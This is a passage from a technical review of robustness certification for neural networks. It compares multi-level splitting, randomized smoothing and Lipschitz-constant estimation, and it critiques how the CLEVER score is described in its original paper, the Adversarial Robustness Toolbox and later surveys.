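and the method estimates each factor from the share of points that survive the round. Each factor is about one tenth, so twelve rounds can reach a rate of $10^{-12}$.

Webb and colleagues tested this on a small collision-detection network with six inputs and 500 properties, 172 of which formal verification had shown could be violated. Their method found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds per property. Uniform sampling with ten billion points took about three minutes per property and found no violation for eight of the 172. For each of those eight, the ten billion points support the claim that violations fill less than $3\times10^{-10}$ of the input region, which may well be true even though the property fails.

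The method also ran on a DenseNet with about two million parameters, where each estimate took five to fifteen minutes. Another experiment used it to track an MNIST network as it was trained to be provably robust to perturbations of up to 0.1 in the $\infty$-norm. The network's robustness to perturbations of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 epochs.

Anyone can check a violation found by multi-level splitting by running the network. If the method finds none, the result is weaker than that of uniform sampling. The method stops and returns zero, with no confidence bound, once its estimate falls below a preset threshold ($e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$, in the training experiment). The proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes perfect sampling at every level, which a finite random walk only approximates. The search also follows falling margins, so it can miss a violating region surrounded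 by points with large margins, even if the region is far larger than the threshold.

Webb and colleagues say that their measure may be the wrong one when there is an effective adversary, because violations can occupy a region whose volume is below the threshold or even zero. They intend it for settings such as autonomous driving, where difficult inputs mostly arise by chance and some rate of failure is acceptable. They also argue that the minimum adversarial distortion is a poor indicator of how common adversarial examples are. CLEVER and multi-level splitting estimate different quantities, so a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the other.

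### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can also support a certificate that covers the whole ball, if the certificate is for a different classifier. In randomized smoothing, one of the certification methods that Luo and colleagues review, the user adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and takes the class that the original network returns most often. Cohen and colleagues (2019) gave the radius used below.

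Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the original network predicts class $c$ at $x$, and 0 otherwise. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every input value, the probability of class $c$ is

$$p(x)=\Pr\big(h(x+\sigma Z)=1\big),$$

where $Z$ is a vector of independent standard normal variables. Write $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function and $\phi$ for its density, and define

$$G(x)=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p(x)).$$

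$G$ is positive exactly when $p(x)>\tfrac12$, and class $c$ is then certain to be the most frequent. So $G$ can take the place of the margin, and its Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm is at most 1 for every original network. To see this, take any unit vector $u$. Then

$$u^\top\nabla p(x)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E\big[h(x+\sigma Z)\,u^\top Z\big]\;\le\;\frac1\sigma\,\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p(x))\big).$$

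The equality comes from differentiating the Gaussian density rather than $h$, so $h$ may be discontinuous. For the inequality, $h$ selects a set of noise vectors with total probability $p(x)$, and the expectation is largest when the set contains the vectors with the largest $u^\top Z$. The derivative of $\Phi^{-1}$ at $p$ is $1/\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, so by the chain rule the factors of $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$ cancel and $\|\nabla G\|_2\le1$ everywhere.

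The theorem from the first section gives a certified radius of $G(x_0)/1=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p(x_0))$. The radius needs no cap because the Lipschitz bound holds on the whole input space.

Only $p(x_0)$ is unknown, and this is a frequency that a sample can measure. Suppose that $\sigma=0.5$, that all of $n=100{,}000$ noisy copies of the image fall in class $c$, and that we accept a failure probability of 0.001. The exact lower confidence bound $\underline p$ solves $\underline p^{\,n}=0.001$, so

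$$\underline p=0.001^{1/100{,}000}\approx0.99993,\qquad r=0.5\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)\approx0.5\times3.81\approx1.9 .$$

This calculation is the same as the one for the uniform sample, but with Gaussian noise and a stricter failure probability. The user has to choose $c$ before drawing these copies, for example by using a small separate sample. If 1 per cent of the copies fell in other classes, the radius would drop to about 1.1. Even ten million copies, all in class $c$, would raise the radius only from 1.9 to 2.4.

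The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. In 784 dimensions, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a typical length of 14, and the chance that it is shorter than 10 is below $10^{-31}$. If the original network returned another class at every point within 10 of the image and class $c$ everywhere else, all 100,000 noisy copies would still almost certainly be classified as $c$, and the smoothed classifier would keep its certified radius of 1.9.

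CLEVER's samples also lie far from the image, which undermines a score meant to describe the network nearby. In smoothing, distant samples are harmless because they define the classifier that receives the certificate. To use that certificate, a user must deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times per prediction. Each prediction also depends on a finite sample, so it has its own small chance of returning the wrong class.

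### Estimating the Lipschitz constant under assumptions

Some methods estimate the Lipschitz constant of the original function, as CLEVER does, and state their assumptions about it. In *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (2023), Huang, Roberts and Calliess prove how many evaluations estimating the constant takes. Huang's Oxford thesis, *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* (2023), presents the same line of work with full constants.

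The functions are twice continuously differentiable on a cube of side $M$ in $d$ dimensions, and no second partial derivative exceeds $K$ in size. An algorithm can query exact function values wherever it likes, and may choose each point in light of earlier answers. If it guarantees an error below $\varepsilon$ in the 2-norm constant of every such function, the number of queries must satisfy

$$n\;\ge\;\Big(\frac{MK}{20\,\varepsilon}\Big)^{d}.$$

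For images with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, achieving an error below $K/40$ takes at least $2^{784}$ queries, or about $10^{236}$. For errors above $K/20$, the formula gives less than one query, so it isn't useful. CLEVER uses gradients instead of function values, but this changes little, because $d+1$ function values at neighbouring points can approximate a gradient to any accuracy.

Huang also gives an algorithm whose number of queries grows at the same rate, $(MK/\varepsilon)^d$. It divides the cube into small cells, fits a linear function to the values in each cell by least squares, and returns the largest norm among the fitted gradients. With exact values and points well spread through every cell, the estimate $\hat L$ comes with an upper bound that holds at finite $n$:

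$$L\;\le\;\hat L+C\,\frac{MK}{n^{1/d}},$$

where $C$ depends on the dimension and on how evenly the points are spread. This bound has no failure probability. It would be equally valid for points on a fixed grid, so the guarantee comes from $K$ and the spread of the points, as in the covering argument, and not from randomness.

If the values contain random noise, the guarantee becomes probabilistic but still holds for a finite number of samples. With Gaussian noise, the number of queries needed grows roughly like $\varepsilon^{-(d+4)}$ instead of $\varepsilon^{-d}$.

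For image classifiers, the bound has the same problems as the covering bound. Extra points barely reduce the correction, and $K$ doesn't exist for ReLU networks and is hard to prove for smooth ones. Huang notes that a loose $K$ still works but slows convergence, and that the algorithm can also run without $K$ as a heuristic.

The method is practical in low dimensions. On a test function with three inputs and noisy values, it got within 0.5 of the true constant in 8.5 seconds. A slope method adapted to noise took about 4,000 seconds because it compares every pair of points.

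*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) gives a finite-sample bound on the probability that uniform sampling misses every pair of points with a nearly maximal slope. The bound is $3\exp(-n\kappa\,\delta^{2d-1})$, where $\delta$ sets the tolerance and $\kappa$ depends on the dimension $d$. It falls exponentially as $n$ grows, but with 784 inputs the exponent contains $\delta^{1567}$.

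### Convergence in the limit

Consistency, meaning that the estimate approaches the true constant as the sample grows without limit, is a weaker result. Consistency alone does not establish how large a sample is needed for a small error, and it gives no upper bound on the constant at any finite sample size.

The convergence that Nazarov and colleagues claim for their adaptive sampling is of this kind, and they leave its rate to future work. They compared their lower bounds with LipMIP's exact constant on small MNIST networks that distinguish 1s from 7s. These are the best of five runs for each method:

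| Hidden layers | Samples | Uniform sampling | Adaptive sampling | LipSDP (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 5,000 | −0.007% | −0.007% | +31% |
| 8 and 8 units | 10,000 | −0.3% | −0.3% | +32% |
| 20 and 20 units | 150,000 | −21% | −17% | +37% |

Sampling gave almost exact estimates on the two smallest networks, but its estimate for a slightly larger one was well below the true constant, despite using at least 15 times as many samples. On that network, adaptive sampling took 45 seconds, while LipMIP computed the exact constant in 6 seconds.

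For a network with five hidden layers of eight units, LipMIP ran out of time, sampling gave 94 and LipSDP gave 429. The true constant is at least 94, so LipSDP's bound is at most 356 per cent too high, and it could be nearly exact if the samples missed the steepest part. Nazarov and colleagues mistakenly conclude that the bound is "very loose" and at least 356 per cent too high.

*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that, for an unknown function observed with noise, no upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can be estimated unless every possible input has been sampled. It instead constructs a lower confidence bound, which lies at or below the true constant with confidence $1-\alpha$. The paper suggests that a large $\alpha$ turns this into an upper bound "in some sense", because overestimates become more likely. But the guarantee is only that the probability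 of an overestimate is at most $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.95 allows overestimates in up to 95 per cent of runs but does not guarantee that any will occur.

### The guarantees compared

Unlike with a smoothing certificate, nobody can state in advance the probability that CLEVER's score is wrong. The table lists the claim made for each method and what has gone wrong if that claim is false.

| Method | Claim | Function concerned | Assumptions | What a failure means |
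|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin divided by a sound upper bound on $L$ | No perturbation below the radius changes the prediction | Original network | Exact arithmetic, or a proof that covers rounding | An error in the proof, the program or the arithmetic |
| Uniform sample without violations | Violations fill less than $3/n$ of the ball, with 95% confidence | Original network | Independent uniform points | An unlucky sample, in at most 5% of runs |
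| Multi-level splitting without violations | The estimated violation rate is below a threshold | Original network | The random walks explore every level well | The walks missed a region, with unknown probability |
| Randomized smoothing | No perturbation below the radius changes the prediction | Smoothed classifier | Gaussian noise, and a class chosen before the count | An unlucky count, with probability at most 0.001 in the example |
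| Least squares on cells, exact values | $L$ is at most the estimate plus a correction | Original function | Two continuous derivatives, a known $K$, well-spread points | The assumed $K$ was too small, or the points left gaps |
| Adaptive gradient sampling | The estimate is at most $L$ and approaches it in the limit | Original network | Valid generalized gradients, and unlimited samples for the limit | An estimate above $L$ means an invalid gradient; a shortfall at finite $n$ breaks no claim |
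| CLEVER | The score estimates a lower bound on the minimum distortion | Original network | Batch maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution with endpoint $L$, and the fit recovers it | The score may exceed the minimum distortion, with unknown probability |

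## How the scores are described and used

Weng and colleagues call the CLEVER score an "estimated lower bound" on the minimum distortion and write in their conclusion that it "comes with strong theoretical guarantees". Those guarantees apply to a formula that contains the true Lipschitz constant, but the score is computed from the same formula with an estimate in place of that constant.

### The original wording

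"Estimated lower bound" can mean an estimate of a quantity that is a lower bound, or a lower bound found by estimation. Only the first meaning fits CLEVER. Suppose that the minimum distortion is 0.5 and that the margin divided by the exact Lipschitz constant is 0.4, which is a lower bound. A fair estimate of that bound could be 30 per cent too high, giving 0.52, which exceeds the minimum distortion and so is not a lower bound.

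The notation makes the two meanings easy to confuse. The paper defines $\beta_L$ as a radius within which no perturbation is adversarial, and adds that such a radius certifies the classifier's robustness. It then introduces CLEVER as "an efficient estimator of the lower bound". By the time the experiments begin, CLEVER "serves as an estimated lower bound, $\beta_L$", so the paper now applies the symbol for the proved radius to the computed score.

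The paper supports each step from the theorem to the score differently:

| Step | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| The margin divided by the local Lipschitz constant is a safe radius, up to $R$ | A proof |
| The largest gradient norm in the ball can serve as that constant | A cited lemma for differentiable networks and a proof for ReLU networks |
| The batch maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution | A limit theorem, without a check of its conditions, and a goodness-of-fit test |
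| The fitted endpoint is close to the largest gradient norm | An inference from the test results |
| The score is below the minimum distortion | Comparisons with attacks, which refute it for some images |

The "strong theoretical guarantees" cover the first two rows, but the number that the algorithm returns depends on the third and fourth as well.

The wording of other passages suits an estimate better than a certificate. For example, Weng and colleagues count the ImageNet images whose score exceeds the distortion an attack found, and call these cases "inaccurate estimations".

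The same group's later papers are more careful. In their October 2018 follow-up, Weng and colleagues write that they derive a new guarantee and estimate the theoretical bounds, which separates the proof from the statistics. Their paper on Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip goes further and labels CLEVER "uncertified", so they knew the difference. But the loosest phrase is in the original paper's list of advantages, where someone choosing a method is likely to look.

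### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

Many users encounter methods like CLEVER through a software library such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library, started at IBM, for attacking and defending machine learning models. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes the library's two CLEVER functions, `clever_t` for the targeted score and `clever_u` for the untargeted one.

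Nicolae and colleagues write that CLEVER "estimates" a lower bound $\gamma$ on the perturbation needed to change the classification, but then guarantee that any input closer than $\gamma$ has the same class. Here $\gamma$ could be read as the true bound, but they also use $\gamma$ for the algorithm's output, and they state that the score "is constructed such that" no input closer than $\gamma$ receives the target class. Someone who relies on that sentence will treat the returned number as a certified radius. Nicolae and colleagues explain that the algorithm estimates the Lipschitz constant, but they don't warn that the estimate may be too low.

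They justify the estimate by saying that the Lipschitz constant generally has no closed-form expression or upper bound. The claim about upper bounds is wrong for ordinary networks, because the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a sound but loose upper bound. Weng and colleagues mention this bound before they introduce CLEVER.

The library caps its score at $R$, as usual, because the estimated constant "might not apply" to larger perturbations. That is correct, but the estimate can also be too low inside the ball, which is a second reason for caution.

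The description also contains a smaller error about target classes. It refers to any change of classification, but the result it cites from Weng and colleagues covers a single target class. This matters for users of `clever_t`. Suppose an image of a 5 can be misclassified as a 3 at distance 0.1, but as an 8 only at distance 0.4. With 8 as the target, `clever_t` could correctly return a number close to 0.4, even though the prediction can change at 0.1. Only `clever_u` covers changes to every other class.

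The printed algorithm has no separate step for a sample in which every gradient is zero, so if we follow it literally, it returns the cap $R$. A program might instead stop with an error at the fit or the division. If the result is $R$, the documented "guarantee" for a completely masked network is just the radius the user entered. Nicolae and colleagues cite the paper by Athalye and colleagues on masked gradients, but not Goodfellow's note on CLEVER.

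Anyone who rebuilds the score from the library's parts also has to check whether the outputs are logits or probabilities. The printed algorithm uses logits for both the margin and the gradients, but the library's general function for class gradients returns gradients of the class probabilities by default. When the softmax is saturated, those gradients can round to zero, which is the failure that differentiating the logits was supposed to avoid. Combining a margin in logits with gradients of probabilities would be worse, because no theorem would justify the quotient even if the maximum were exact.

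The library's module of robustness metrics includes both CLEVER and a measure called empirical robustness. The two use different units, so comparing them directly doesn't show whether an attack refutes a CLEVER score. Empirical robustness divides the size of each successful perturbation by the norm of the input and then averages the results. If an image has norm 10 and an attack changes its class with a perturbation of size 2, the image contributes 0.2. A CLEVER score of 0.5 for that image exceeds 0.2 but is only a quarter of the attack's distortion, so the attack does not refute it. A valid comparison needs the unnormalized distortion for the same image and the same norm.

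Nicolae and colleagues say that the module's third measure, loss sensitivity, estimates the model's Lipschitz constant, but the formula averages the gradient norm of the loss over the test inputs. This average can't exceed the largest of those norms and will usually be well below it. For users who need a guarantee, the library also includes a wrapper for randomized smoothing.

### Surveys

Huang and colleagues list CLEVER under the heading "Approaches with Statistical Guarantees". But in their entry on it, they cite Goodfellow's objection that the method finds only a statistical approximation of the lower bound, and they conclude that it has a soundness problem.

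The heading and the entry conflict, and the entry is right. The heading also covers an approach that measures how frequent and severe adversarial examples are, and that assumes in its calculation that the network is locally linear. The category seems to group methods that use statistics, whether or not they bound their own error. The entry mentions only Goodfellow's point that an estimate is not a bound, and omits that masked gradients can inflate the score.

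Eight years later, the survey by Luo and colleagues states that CLEVER and similar approaches scale well and often give tight empirical estimates, "yet they do not provide formal certificates". It repeats this point in a section called "Certifiable Robustness via Local Lipschitz Bound", where a method that provides no certificates is out of place. That section does not explain why the estimates are not certificates, and the survey's bibliography omits Goodfellow's note.

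It also says that CLEVER "improves tightness". An upper bound gets tighter as it decreases towards the true constant. CLEVER's estimate can fall below the true constant, and that error looks like a further gain in tightness to someone who sees only the number.

The survey describes the method less carefully than it judges it. It says that the adversarial perturbation is "bounded above" by the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. Read literally, this reverses the theorem, which says that perturbations up to that size are *not* adversarial, so the quotient is a lower bound on the size of adversarial perturbations. The formula also omits the cap at $R$, which is needed because the survey uses a local constant.

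Luo and colleagues also leave out an assumption when they simplify the extreme value theorem. They define the extreme value as the limit of the largest of $n$ gradient norms as $n$ grows, and say that its distribution must belong to one of the three extreme value families. That limit is a single number, so it belongs to none of them. The theorem instead shifts and rescales the maximum before taking the limit, and it requires conditions on the rescaled maximum that ReLU networks fail to meet. Readers of the simplified version have no reason to check those conditions.

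The survey mixes up estimates and bounds for power iteration as well as for CLEVER. It describes power iteration as giving an "upper-bound estimate" of a weight matrix's spectral norm, although power iteration approaches that norm from below.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025), a doctoral thesis, includes the survey as its literature review, so its treatment of CLEVER is not independent of the survey's.

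### Where a decision rests on the estimate

Su and colleagues' comparison of 18 ImageNet models is the least demanding use of CLEVER. It uses the scores to rank models, not to establish a safe radius, and its main finding came from attacks, so no safety conclusion depends on the scores. However, the ranking is reliable only if the errors are similar across models. Suppose the exact Lipschitz constants would give model A an average radius of 0.30 and model B one of 0.25. If the estimated constants are 10 per cent too low for A and 37 per cent too low for B, the scores become 0.33 and 0.40, and the order reverses.

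Motion planning puts more weight on the estimate. Knuth and colleagues plan with a learned model of a robot, so they need to know how wrong the model can be at states where they have no data. Let $e(x)$ be the model's error at $x$, and let $x_i$ be a state where they have measured it. If $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the error, then

$$\|e(x)\|\le\|e(x_i)\|+L\,\|x-x_i\|.$$

For example, suppose the measured error is 0.02 and the distance is 0.1. If $L$ is estimated at 0.5, the bound is 0.07, and a planner might accept a path that tolerates errors of up to 0.1. If the true constant is 1.5, the error could reach 0.17 and the robot could hit something.

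Knuth and colleagues state that the robot stays safe if the Lipschitz estimate is valid, so readers can see which assumption the safety claim depends on.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* has the stricter goal of keeping a learning system from ever violating a constraint as it explores a real environment, even during training. The method takes as prior knowledge a Lipschitz constant, which one can estimate with the extreme value method. From this constant and the observed transitions, it works out a set of possible next states for each state and action. It then confines exploration to a "feasible zone" in which every possible next state is acceptable and also lies in the zone.

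The paper's safety argument requires the model to be well calibrated, meaning that its set of possible next states always contains the true one. An underestimate of the Lipschitz constant can break this condition. Suppose an action taken in one state led to state 0.5, a new state lies 0.2 away from the first, and states above 0.8 are unsafe. With an estimated constant of 1, the model predicts that the same action in the new state will lead somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, so the action looks safe. If the true constant is 2, the next state could be as high as 0.9, which is unsafe. The formal guarantee assumes calibration, so it doesn't cover this case.

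The problem is harder for a system that explores safely because, as the paper explains, it can collect data only inside its current feasible zone. If the transitions used to estimate the constant also come from that zone, they contain no information about a steeper region outside it, even though the system needs the constant to extrapolate there.

The paper reports no constraint violations in its experiments on classic control tasks. The method worked in those runs, but an estimated constant could still be too low in another environment. The size of the feasible zone wouldn't reveal the error, because an underestimated constant would shrink the sets of possible next states, which would enlarge the zone and make exploration look more successful.
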